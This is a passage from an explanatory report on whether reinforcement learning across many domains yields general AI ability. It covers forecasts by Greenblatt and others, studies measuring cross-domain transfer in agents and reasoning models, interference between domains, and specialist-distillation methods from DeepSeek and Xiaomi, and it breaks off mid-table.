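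Sutton thinks forgetting can be fixed. He would give each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and keep adding new random units to the network. Javed thinks developers couldn't apply this method to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch. He and Sutton have not yet shown that the method works at that scale.

The start-up Trajectory retrains models for individual firms. According to Inc. Russia, customers connect an open model to their work applications and collect feedback on its performance. The platform then uses that feedback to train the model further. Harvey and Rogo use the platform to teach models to analyse contracts and value businesses. Retraining a model for each firm is closer to what Patel wants than Cursor's pooled updates are, but a firm still has to collect enough feedback for a training run.

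Research on models that change their own weights is at an early stage. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment from November in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them and, in the best result, raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model ended five of the eight sessions in that part of the experiment by withdrawing its edit, and every session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a more hopeful case for such methods and argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume.

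Other companies leave the large model unchanged and build the learning around it. Devotion AI Labs is developing smaller models that would learn how an organisation works and use this to rewrite the prompts its employees send to a frontier model. Its chief scientist, Mark Girolami, attributes the lack of continual learning mainly to how people design and deploy AI systems, and not necessarily to a limit of the architecture. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) connects the problem with a McKinsey survey of 1,719 executives, of whom 80% said AI had made them more productive but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's earnings. Patel would expect such a gap if models can't learn how a company works. Amodei would expect one too, because large firms take time to get new software through legal review, security checks and procurement,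 and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

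## The view that wider training keeps progress on its existing trend

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects better and broader environments to contribute a good deal to AI progress, but thinks that progress has depended on such contributions for years. On this view, a laboratory that buys environments for hundreds of fields is doing what it must to keep improving at the usual rate, so we cannot infer from the purchases that progress will speed up sharply or stall.

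### Why good environments may not cause a jump

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt (2025) responds to a prediction he kept hearing. People told him that developers had scaled up RL with poor environments because good ones were hard to get quickly, and that models would improve much faster than before once developers had good ones.

He had recently given up a similar hope. At the start of 2025 he thought that a large increase in RL might produce very fast progress that year, with models soon completing half of the software tasks that take a person eight hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reports that the increase happened but no very large jump followed. METR, which measures how long the tasks that models can complete would take people, had found somewhat faster progress than before. He lowered his estimated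 probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%.

His main argument is that better environments are already "priced in", meaning that the existing trend reflects them. He thinks they drove a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so further improvement would continue the trend, which would slow without it. He says the same of other advances. Each looks big enough to the people working on it to bend the trend line, but the line is the combined result of them all. It has stayed straight because developers' total effort has grown exponentially.

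Greenblatt counts perhaps two massive breaks in AI trends in about twenty years: deep learning at scale, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and possibly the scaling of generative pre-training, starting with GPT-1. That is about one per decade, though he also considers one every seven years or one every twenty plausible. If breaks occur at random once a decade on average, the chance of at least one in any two years is about 18%, and his range of rates gives 10% to 25%. Better environments would be only one possible cause of such a break.

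One objection is that companies had barely begun to work on the quality of environments, so the past trend couldn't reflect it. Greenblatt replies that the people and money have to come from some other project, which was probably not much less useful. If a laboratory moves a tenth of its research effort to environments and that tenth becomes 50% more productive, total progress rises by only 5%. To double total progress, that tenth would have to become eleven times as productive. Greenblatt accepts that work on environments could be that productive, but he saw little public evidence of it.

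He puts a similar limit on the gain from fixing botched training runs. He thinks developers will always botch their largest runs to some extent, because they move to a bigger scale before they have mastered the last one. But a developer with serious problems could train at a quarter of the size until it solved them. Fixing the problems is therefore unlikely to help more than a fourfold increase in compute would, which he equates with about half a year of progress.

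Some people also expected a jump in progress from the method OpenAI had used to reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the answers are proofs in ordinary language. Greenblatt guessed that this was a real advance in grading such answers, but equal to less than three months of software progress. He thought it might help with qualities that tests miss, such as how readable code is.

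Models that build their own training environments could in principle speed up progress. Greenblatt expects the speed-up to be gradual, because models will help people build mediocre environments well before they can build good ones alone. He guessed that engineers take a few days to build a good new type of environment. On that estimate, a model would need to succeed about 80% of the time on 24-hour tasks to build one alone, which he thought was roughly three years away.

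### The replies

The best objection is that AI companies may not price in good investments the way financial markets do. Traders who notice a bargain can buy it until the price rises. One reader of *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* doubted that AI companies can respond in the same way, because they are short of people and of opportunities to test ideas. A laboratory could know that better environments were an excellent investment and still take two years to build them. Greenblatt's reply about shifting effort assumes that laboratories already use their effort about equally well everywhere, and a shortage of skilled people could make that false.

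Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, estimated the delay from how long other companies took to match OpenAI's success with chatbots. Anthropic took about a year and a half, and Google took more than two years. If RL with verifiable rewards is as hard to learn, he argued, companies would start doing it well in 2026 or 2027. The disappointing first half of 2025 would then be weak evidence of what mature RL can do.

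Other readers questioned the trend itself. One pointed out that METR's line is noisy, covers only about two years if the oldest models are left out, and doesn't measure what most people care about. He still agreed with Greenblatt's conclusion, and thought a slowdown by 2027 was more likely than a speed-up. *Straight lines on graphs*, an essay on METR's measurements, adds that about 20 data points are too few to reliably distinguish a break in the trend from noise.

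This view also depends on which trend is meant. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, cites an Epoch AI index of about 40 benchmarks that has risen two to three times faster since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, although he notes that other readings of the data give a smaller acceleration. If RL caused the faster rate, the current trend already includes one large benefit from RL. Greenblatt's argument would then be that more and better environments are needed to keep that rate up, which is a weaker claim than that RL never made much difference.

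Users' impressions don't settle whether progress has stayed on trend. One programmer who replied to Greenblatt found that GPT-5 could usually test and repair code in his company's real codebase, which Claude Opus 4 had almost never managed. Another found GPT-5 much worse than Claude at similar work. A third suggested that each team needs a certain level of reliability before a model is useful, so steady progress feels like a leap when a model reaches that level and like stagnation afterwards.

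A reader on Redwood Research's site thought Greenblatt had given too little weight to models that build training environments, which could be a route to self-improvement. Greenblatt later wrote that it isn't easy to check whether an environment is sound, which is a reason for caution. A model can test a program by running it, but a faulty environment may run without errors and still train the model to do the wrong thing.

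### Greenblatt's change of view in 2026

By the spring of 2026, Greenblatt had raised his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. He had expected progress in 2026 to be a little slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be a good deal faster. He explains the change in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), which is about software engineering (SWE) tasks that a computer can easily check.

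Several models in a row had beaten his expectations, and he had seen models finish software projects that would take a person months or years. He thinks easy checking helps in two ways. It gives the developer a reward to train on, and it lets the trained model write its own tests and keep fixing its work until they pass, so the model can recover from poor decisions. In his own trials, models did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on very large software projects. On a hard AI research task, which depended more on choosing good ideas, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress.

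The update made him more optimistic about RL, but not because of better environments. He expected a large increase in training compute in 2026, probably mostly for pre-training. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump made by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, quotes his guess that larger or better pre-training was substantially responsible for that generation of models. His forecast of steady progress therefore did badly, but his narrower claim that environments wouldn't cause a leap may still be right. He made the guess about pre-training from outside the companies, which publish too little for anyone to check it.

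His account of "taste", meaning good judgement in cases that aren't straightforward, is more relevant to training across many domains. He thinks taste doesn't currently carry over well between domains, and comes from either pre-training or RL in the domain itself. He estimates that pre-training progresses at a third to a half of the overall rate. If he is right, models will keep improving in fields that have no RL environments of their own, but their judgement there will fall further behind their judgement in fields with heavy RL.

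Greenblatt is more hopeful about transfer between closely related tasks. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, a debate from the summer of 2026, he proposed training models on many small AI experiments, such as improving a model the size of GPT-2 on eight chips. He expected transfer to full-scale AI research to be "pretty good, but not amazing". His opponent, Dwarkesh Patel, thinks that data from human experts underlies most current progress. Greenblatt replied that models don't behave like narrow savants, and that they can already do most machine learning research work as well as mediocre researchers.

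### Covering domains in order of value

A developer can profit from training on one field after another even if transfer between fields is weak. It can pick the most valuable field where success is measurable, train on it, sell the result, and move to the next. Wiblin explains that coding came first because programs are easy to check, programmers' high pay creates a large market, and AI companies want to automate their own research. A reader of Redwood Research's blog guessed that laboratories would continue this way, rushing into lucrative fields that give quick feedback, and that models would become more specialised as a result.

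Another commenter on Greenblatt's post sorted fields by whether the task is well bounded and whether the laboratory has its own experts. Contest programming met both conditions, and OpenAI's o3 did extremely well at it in December 2024. Work in messy codebases came next, because laboratories employ plenty of programmers. Spreadsheets and slides came later, since they are open-ended and laboratories had few finance professionals. OpenAI was hiring some at the time to help build tests for financial agents.

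Greenblatt thought $1 billion a year for environments was plausible for a company that spent tens of billions. This would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. According to Epoch AI, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, although Greenblatt put Anthropic's total spending for 2025 at about $6 billion.

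$1 billion spread evenly over 300 fields is about $3.3 million per field. If the environments stay useful for two years and the developer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as gross profit, about 14,000 additional customers paying $20 a month would cover the cost of one field's environments. If the RL compute costs ten times as much as the environments, as Greenblatt expects, covering both would take about 150,000 customers. Accounting could easily supply that many, but many smaller professions could not.

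The developer starts with the most valuable fields, so each later one tends to add less. Revenue growth from new fields will slow unless environments become cheaper or earlier training makes the next field easier. If partial transfer from earlier training halved the cost of each new field, fields with half as many customers would become worth covering.

Sales can also grow in jumps while capability grows steadily. One commenter described how sales could jump once models could use Excel, Salesforce and Photoshop properly, since a great deal of paid work depends on those programs. He ultimately didn't believe this, because spreadsheet tools were already improving month by month and wider training was probably part of the trend. Revenue did then rise sharply, though coding agents led the growth. Wiblin puts the combined growth of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annualised 700% over the six months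 to mid-2026.

### Rare tasks and work specific to one firm

A list of fields ranked by value has to end somewhere, and it will leave out a lot of work. Suppose the list leaves out 10,000 kinds of task, each worth $100,000 a year in extra sales. Together they are worth $1 billion a year, but on the same assumptions as before, each returns only $100,000 of profit over two years, so no developer would spend $3.3 million on any of them. They would all become worthwhile if automatic generation brought the full cost of covering a task, including compute, below $100,000.

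Work specific to one firm is harder to reach this way, because the developer can't see the records and habits that define success there. The biologist's slides in Patel's argument are an example. METR's human comparison times come from people who are new to a codebase, and Wiblin thinks someone who knows it well might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases. A ten-hour task on METR's scale could then take an employee an hour, so a model that matches the newcomer would still be far from replacing the employee.

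Long jobs that involve other people raise a further problem. One of Greenblatt's readers asked whether training for month-long work would require environments that run for a month, and how a simulation could capture the real people involved in that work. A developer can run simulated colleagues faster than real ones, but Sutton's objection to simulations applies to them.

Benchmarks may hide these gaps. *Straight lines on graphs* raises the possibility that measured progress covers an ever narrower share of real tasks, because both tests and RL environments are easier to build for tasks that are easy to check automatically. If a developer covered fields in order of value and measurability, scores would stay on trend while rare and firm-specific work improved more slowly.

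### Where the three views part

Each view depends on particular answers to four questions.

| | Broad training produces general ability | Models lack the ability to learn on the job | Wider training sustains the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transfer** | Gains carry over strongly to untrained fields, and more strongly as developers add fields. | Gains don't extend far enough to supply the judgement and context that each workplace requires. | Gains carry over in part, mostly between related tasks. The commercial version can work with very little transfer. |
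| **Supply of environments** | Developers can build enough varied, realistic environments to reach broad transfer. | No supply is enough, because much work differs between firms and changes from day to day. | Quality and quantity rise steadily with spending and better methods, without a sudden breakthrough. |
| **Rewards for unverifiable work** | Skills from checkable tasks carry over to the rest, or graders' judgements are good enough to train on. | Rewards designed before release can't replace what a worker learns from corrections on the job. | Grading improves gradually, and fields that are hard to check continue to lag behind software. |
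| **Returns to compute** | Larger RL runs keep producing predictable gains across many fields. | More compute raises scores on trained tasks without making models learn from experience as people do. | Any single method has diminishing returns, and growing budgets and new methods make up for them. |

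## How far training in one domain improves others

The most direct way to measure transfer is to train a model in one domain and test it in others. Several research groups have done this since 2025, some with agents that act step by step in a small simulated world and others with models that answer self-contained problems. The agents usually improved a lot in the domain they trained in and little in others. The models trained on self-contained problems improved more in other domains than the agents did, although part of that gain probably came from learning how to present an answer.

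### Agents in five small environments

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in one of five text-based environments at a time. In WebShop, the model searches an online shop for a product that fits a description. In SearchQA, it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it makes items from Minecraft recipes, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves through a grid of rooms.

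Each training run used GRPO with eight rollouts per task. Xi and colleagues tested every model in all five environments, with at most 20 turns per attempt. Scores are held-in for the environment a model trained in and held-out for the other four. The table gives the gains over the untrained model, in points out of 100.

| Training environment | 7B, held-in | 7B, held-out average | 3B, held-in | 3B, held-out average |
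|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | +72.6 | +6.3 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | +18.1 | +4.7 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | +59.4 | −0.7 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | +78.6 | +4.9 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | +24.7 | +1.4 |
| **Average** | **+41.5** | **+3.4** | **+50.7** | **+3.3** |

The 7B model's average gain was about twelve times as large in the environment it trained in as in held-out environments. About 60% of the total held-out gain came from BabyAI, which has only 90 test tasks. The model's BabyAI score rose whichever other environment it had trained in, by 10.6 points on average. The average gain across the other four environments was 1.7 points, and the scores on SearchQA and ALFWorld fell slightly.

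Transfer within an environment was much stronger. When the 7B model trained on only the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The model had clearly learned more than the answers to particular tasks, but most of what it learned was specific to WebShop.

Xi and colleagues attribute the uneven results to differences in interfaces and in the background knowledge that tasks require. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and got irrelevant products. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details and could pick them out of the results. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on this list,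 which WebShop doesn't provide.

They also think skills carry over easily to TextCraft and BabyAI because these need little background knowledge. They think ALFWorld and SearchQA benefit less because both check actions strictly and give little feedback. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, so an agent can't tell what it did wrong.

Some of the study's data don't fit this explanation. The same BabyAI training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, although that model had seen the same lists of actions. The study also classifies its environments by five properties, including strict checking of actions, and TextCraft and ALFWorld match on all five. Yet training in other environments raised the 7B model's TextCraft score by 4.2 points on average and lowered its ALFWorld score by 1.4.

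Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. Its score in the first environment fell by only 2.0 points on average. The largest drop was 9.3 points, on TextCraft after further training on SearchQA. They conclude that a model trained this way generally does at least as well in the second environment as one trained only there. For example, the model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for a model trained only on TextCraft.

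Their full results are less encouraging. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the model that trained in both environments in turn ended with a lower score in the second than the model that trained only there, and the average difference over all 20 pairs was −2.3 points. The earlier training may still have let the model reach its score in fewer steps, which would save compute, but final scores can't show this.

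Training on a mixture of all five environments gave results similar to training on them one after another. However, the order of training affected how well the model did in environments it had never trained in. After training on BabyAI and then SearchQA, the model scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft than after training on them in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that going from an easier environment to a harder one helps.

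### The "generalization tax"

Some agents get worse outside their training domain. In the Meta study *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They used four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes without getting them stuck) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, even after extensive RL, so they first fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

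From this starting point, 150 steps of RL raised the success rate in the training environment by 20 to 61 percentage points. In all twelve comparisons with another environment, the success rate fell, by an average of a little over 4 points, or about a fifth of the starting level.

The size of the loss depended on the training environment, and Liu and colleagues link it to two of the environment's properties. State information richness is the amount of text the agent has to process at each step, measured in characters. Planning complexity is how hard it is to make a long plan. They estimate it by the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps.

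| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Average change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

Training on SciWorld and Sokoban, which are high on both measures, did the least damage to other abilities. ALFWorld's states are short, and WebShop's tasks require little planning. Realism didn't seem to help, since training on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, preserved other abilities better than training on ALFWorld, a simulated household. However, one can make two properties fit almost any ranking of four environments, and SciWorld's attempts were only 1.5 steps longer than ALFWorld's. Liu and colleagues call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

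Another possible explanation is that models that gained more in their training domain lost more in others. ALFWorld produced the largest gain and the largest loss, and SciWorld the smallest of each. To check this, the researchers trained on Sokoban for 300 steps. The in-domain gain rose to 68 points, more than ALFWorld's 61, but the average loss in other domains was 4.7 points, still below ALFWorld's 6.7. The longer training did increase this loss, which had been 3.7 points after 150 steps.

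They then tested the first property by adding irrelevant text to the training states in about half of the attempts. For example, a household scene might mention a monitor showing a shopping page. The goal, actions and reward stayed the same. For the model trained on WebShop, this raised the ALFWorld score from 17.0% to 25.8%, above its level before RL, and cut the average loss elsewhere from 4.7 points to 0.3. The added text improved the models trained on ALFWorld and Sokoban by only about 1 point on average. This is better evidence than the ranking because only the text changed, but the gains may come from distraction preventing bad habits during training rather than from rich environments teaching general skills.

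Reasoning before each action mattered more. A model trained on ALFWorld to act without writing out its reasoning still did well there, but it scored 1.0% on WebShop, compared with 30.5% when trained with reasoning. Earlier fine-tuning limited losses on WebShop but not on Sokoban. After RL on Sokoban, the fine-tuned model lost 11% of its WebShop score, while a version that had learned WebShop from a short RL run lost 56%. On Sokoban, which the fine-tuning hadn't covered, the fine-tuned model lost more than the other version after RL on WebShop.

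The two studies of agents disagree on whether transfer is slightly positive or slightly negative. Training on ALFWorld raised the 7B Qwen model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3 but lowered the Llama model's from 38.3 to 30.5. The Llama model had already been trained on WebShop, so it had fewer easy gains left and more to forget, which may explain the difference. But the studies also used different model families and settings.

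### Mathematics, code and puzzles

Studies of self-contained problems find more transfer, though the amount depends heavily on the target domain. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables.

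The model improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other domains, but improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly when trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pre-training had covered the first three thoroughly, so almost any RL on reasoning could bring out abilities the model already had. The pattern was nearly the same for the 32B model, with some additional transfer to tables.

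Training in other domains raised scores more on a domain's easier tests than on its harder ones. Scores on simple programming exercises rose clearly, while those on AIME and recent competition programming rose much less. When Cheng and colleagues kept mostly the harder mathematics problems in the training data, the AIME score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Selecting tasks to maximise gains in one field may therefore reduce performance in another.

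Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined whether training in mathematics alone improves models in other domains. They compared more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most had failed to carry their gains in mathematics over to other domains. Models trained with RL did better at this than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. Because the published models differed in many other ways, the researchers also ran a controlled test on Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one version by RL, using the correct answers to a set of mathematics problems, and two others to imitate a stronger model's solutions to the same problems.

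To compare models, they used a Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain on a group of other tests by the average relative gain on mathematics:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}$$

The RL model had an index of 79.6 on other reasoning tests and 29.3 on tests that need little reasoning, such as instruction-following tests. Both imitating models had negative indices on the second group.

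These numbers exaggerate the transfer, because a relative gain is large when the starting score is low. On ACPBench, a test of planning, the RL model went from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it went from 42.6% to 57.7%, a gain of 35%. ACPBench accounts for nearly nine tenths of the relative gain on other reasoning tests, and CoQA, a test of conversational questions on which the base model scored 10.0%, accounts for a similar share in the remaining group. The imitating models also reached almost 70% on ACPBench, which suggests that the base model may just have been bad at giving answers in the expected form.

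With ACPBench and CoQA excluded, the RL model gained 26.1 percentage points on mathematics, 9.5 on other reasoning tests and 4.0 on the remaining tests. This is still good evidence of transfer from a single domain, and the gains are much larger in proportion than the agents' gains. By contrast, both imitating models' scores on the remaining tests still fell with CoQA excluded, by about 21 and 30 points.

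The largest claims of transfer come from *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. The researchers trained a 3B Qwen2.5 model on one category at a time. Training on games raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%, a gain of 21.8 percentage points, which the paper prints as 21.8%. Training on algorithmic puzzles raised algebra by 29.1 points and geometry by 22.3. Other effects were small or negative. For example, training on algebra or games lowered the score on abstract grid puzzles by about 2 points.

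The gain from training on games is odd because the model hardly got better at games. Its score on a game it hadn't practised rose from 0% to 3.3%. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that it learned to work within constraints, which is also useful in algebra. It may equally have learned something much simpler, such as how to lay out its answer.

Later studies confirm that transfer is uneven. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) used a similar design with mathematics, code and puzzles. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) again found that the effect on other domains varied sharply with the training domain. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that transfer between checkable and open-ended work is stronger in one direction than the other, and depends partly on the kind of reward.

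### Four explanations for a higher score

A better score in an untrained domain can come from a better answer format, greater persistence, familiarity with the tools or better reasoning. All four help customers, but they have different consequences for a developer planning to train on hundreds of domains.

**Answer format.** If a grader checks only the text inside a box, a correct answer outside it gets no credit. Stojanovski and colleagues gave the model a reward of 0.2 for correct formatting, in addition to 1.0 for a correct answer, and its rewards jumped early in training as it learned the format. The tests counted only correct answers, but a model that had learned the format could still score higher on them. To measure how much formatting contributed, they could have rewarded a second model for format alone and compared its algebra score with that of the model trained on games.

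Problems with answer format can also hide a model's ability. Cheng and colleagues took two 32B models from other groups, both trained mainly on mathematics, and tested them on logic-grid puzzles that gave partial credit. The models scored 0.5% and 1.2%. Random guesses would probably have filled several per cent of a large grid correctly, so many of the models' answers were probably unreadable or unfinished.

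*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) ruled out formatting as the source of improvement by testing on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the base model already formatted its answers correctly. The base model scored 0.83. After RL on a different mathematical task, it scored 0.88 with the same prompt, while supervised fine-tuning alone gave no improvement. Cheng and colleagues tried to limit the effect of formatting by training until scores levelled off and by repeating their experiments on the 32B model, which follows instructions better.

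An agent may succeed in a new environment because it has learned persistence, meaning that it keeps going, checks its work and tries something else after a failure. This could explain why environments with long tasks did less damage in Meta's study. But RL can make attempts shorter. Training on easy BabyAI tasks cut the 3B model's average attempt there from 10.8 turns to 4.2. Keeping going isn't enough either. Xi and colleagues describe an agent trained on ALFWorld that repeated almost the same search in SearchQA until it failed. Researchers could isolate the effect of persistence by testing models on short and long tasks in the new domain, with the same limit on turns. If performance improved only on the long tasks, persistence would be the likely reason.

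**Shared tools.** SearchQA probably helped with WebShop because both have a search box. Developers could benefit from this kind of transfer between professions that share a tool, such as accounting and logistics planning, which both use spreadsheets. Researchers could detect it by changing the tool, for example by renaming its commands, while keeping the domain the same, and then changing the domain while keeping the tool the same. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that earlier studies of reasoning transfer, including those by Cheng and Huan, trained models without tools. Shared tools therefore can't explain those studies' results.

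**Shared reasoning.** The remaining possibility is that a model has learned ways of thinking that work in several fields, such as splitting a problem into cases or testing a claim against an example. The GSM8K result is the clearest evidence for this, although both the training and the test were mathematical. Huan and colleagues found a gain in a more distant field, on science questions, but they controlled less well for format.

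Even a real gain in reasoning may come from an ability the model already had. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics after training on random or deliberately wrong rewards, while other model families improved much less. A run with random rewards is a useful control, because any gain it reproduces can't come from what the grader rewarded. Gains also differed between models in Reasoning Gym, where RL on its mathematical tasks raised a 3B Qwen model's score on the MATH set by 9.7 points and a Llama model of the same size gained 1.1.

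A model needs to learn an answer format or a habit of persistence only a few times, so neither would add much by the three-hundredth domain. Learning to use a tool helps in every field that uses it, but the developer has to train the model on each important tool. The comparison Amodei and Mechanize's founders make with the GPT models holds only if training also teaches something closer to reasoning that applies across domains, or an ability to adapt to unfamiliar tools.

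### Small models and short tasks

The models in the controlled experiments had 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, and most had 14 billion or fewer. Larger models may transfer more between fields. The 32B model's small additional gain on tables suggests this, but it is a single comparison within one model family. Most of this research also uses Qwen models, which improve so readily with RL on mathematics that the results may not apply to other models.

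The tasks are also short. The reasoning models answered a single question at a time, and Xi and colleagues' agents had at most 20 turns. The agents' environments typically fit into a page of text, far less than the 2,500 linked records in Corecraft's simulated retailer. A skill that matters over a week of office work, such as noticing that an earlier assumption was false, would barely affect these scores.

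Pre-training complicates the comparison further. WebShop, ALFWorld and most of the mathematics tests were public before developers trained these models, and Minecraft recipes are widely available online. If a model had already read about an environment that was meant to be new to it, RL in other domains might only have helped it use that knowledge, which would look like transfer to an unfamiliar environment. Newly written environments would be a better test if researchers kept them private until after the experiment.

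The results so far fit Greenblatt's expectation of partial transfer, mostly between related tasks. They are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Sutton's remark that nobody is seeing transfer anywhere, although he would dispute that a higher score is enough to show transfer. They are weaker evidence about the optimists' main claim, which concerns broad training, because a model trained in only one environment has had the narrowest training possible.

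## Training one model on many domains, and whether more domains help on new ones

Developers can train one model on many domains by putting tasks from every domain into each batch, by training on the domains one after another, or by training a specialist in each domain and having a single model learn from them all. Xi and colleagues got similar results from the first two methods in their five small environments. Developers of large models still have to choose carefully, because training in one domain can undo what the model has learned in another.

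### Interference between domains

Training in every domain changes the same weights. In each step, the algorithm computes a gradient, which lists how the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) would respond to a small increase in each weight, and then moves the weights in the opposite direction. If a step of size η uses only the gradient from domain A, the loss in domain B changes by approximately

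$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta \, \langle g_A, g_B \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two gradients' matching entries. If the gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive and practice in A also improves B. If it is negative, practice in A makes B worse, which researchers call interference.

Suppose a model had only two weights, with a gradient of (1, 2) in domain A and (2, −1.5) in domain B. The dot product is 2 − 3 = −1, so a step on A alone, with learning rate η, lowers A's loss by 5η and raises B's by η. A step on the average of the two gradients, (1.5, 0.25), lowers A's loss by 2η and B's by about 2.6η. Mixing the domains keeps B's loss from rising, but A improves less than half as fast as it would alone.

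*Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), a technical report on the Chinese company Tencent's commercial search assistant, describes how its researchers used GRPO to train a variant of Tencent's Hunyuan3 model on search tasks only. The model kept getting better at searching, but its scores fell on most tests of general ability, especially in mathematics, science and logic. The loss mattered to Tencent because people also ask a search assistant to write documents and solve problems. Liu and colleagues saw similar losses in much smaller agents.

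### Mixing domains or taking them in turn

If every batch contains every domain, the gradients will reflect any large drift away from one of them. But a single training run then has to suit all the domains, even though a mathematics answer may take minutes to generate and a computer-use task may take hours. The best settings also differ between domains. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a later model than R1, says that domains benefit from different strengths of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none.

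Training on one domain at a time lets a developer choose settings for each domain and teach basic skills first. But the model can forget what it learned earlier, because later batches contain no tasks from the earlier domains. For this reason, DeepSeek merged its training on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences into a single RL stage, and reports that this avoided the catastrophic forgetting that multi-stage training often causes.

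*Transferability for General Reasoning* found hardly any difference between training on mathematics first and mixing all the domains from the start. It trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-3B, on the same six reasoning domains that Cheng and colleagues had used. Training on mathematics first and the other five domains afterwards gave average scores of 32.0% for Qwen and 29.7% for Llama, while picking a domain at random for each step gave 31.8% and 29.2%. Training lasted fewer than 200 steps, though, and forgetting may be a bigger problem in longer runs.

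### Training specialists and distilling them

Some developers train a separate model for each domain, then combine the models' skills in a single model through distillation. In distillation, one model learns to reproduce the behaviour of another.

For V3.2, DeepSeek started with one pre-trained model and used a separate large RL run to make a specialist from it in each of six domains: mathematics, programming, general logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agentic coding and agentic search. The specialists then generated training examples in their domains, and DeepSeek trained the final model on these examples, along with material for writing and general questions. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the resulting model performed just below the specialists, and a further stage of RL on a mix of tasks closed the gap. That stage used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks and rubrics for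 general requests.

Xiaomi's method, described in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, differs mainly in the last step. Xiaomi first fine-tuned a general model on millions of examples. It then trained specialist teachers, most of them by RL, for search, coding, other tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. In the third stage the general model, now the student, wrote its own answers, and the teacher for that domain scored every token. The advantage of a token is

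$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)} + \alpha A_{\text{outcome}}$$

Here π is the probability a model gives to the token. The second term adds the ordinary advantage from a grader, weighted by α. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the first term is log 2, or +0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student 0.5, the first term is −2.30.

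Because every token gets its own advantage, the student learns much more from each attempt than it would from an outcome reward alone. It also learns from its own mistakes, whereas a student trained only on specialists' examples sees few of the situations its own outputs lead to. This is a good reason for DeepSeek to follow the examples with more RL.

Xiaomi tested the student before and after this stage, and compared it with the best teacher for each test. The scores are percentages.

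| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
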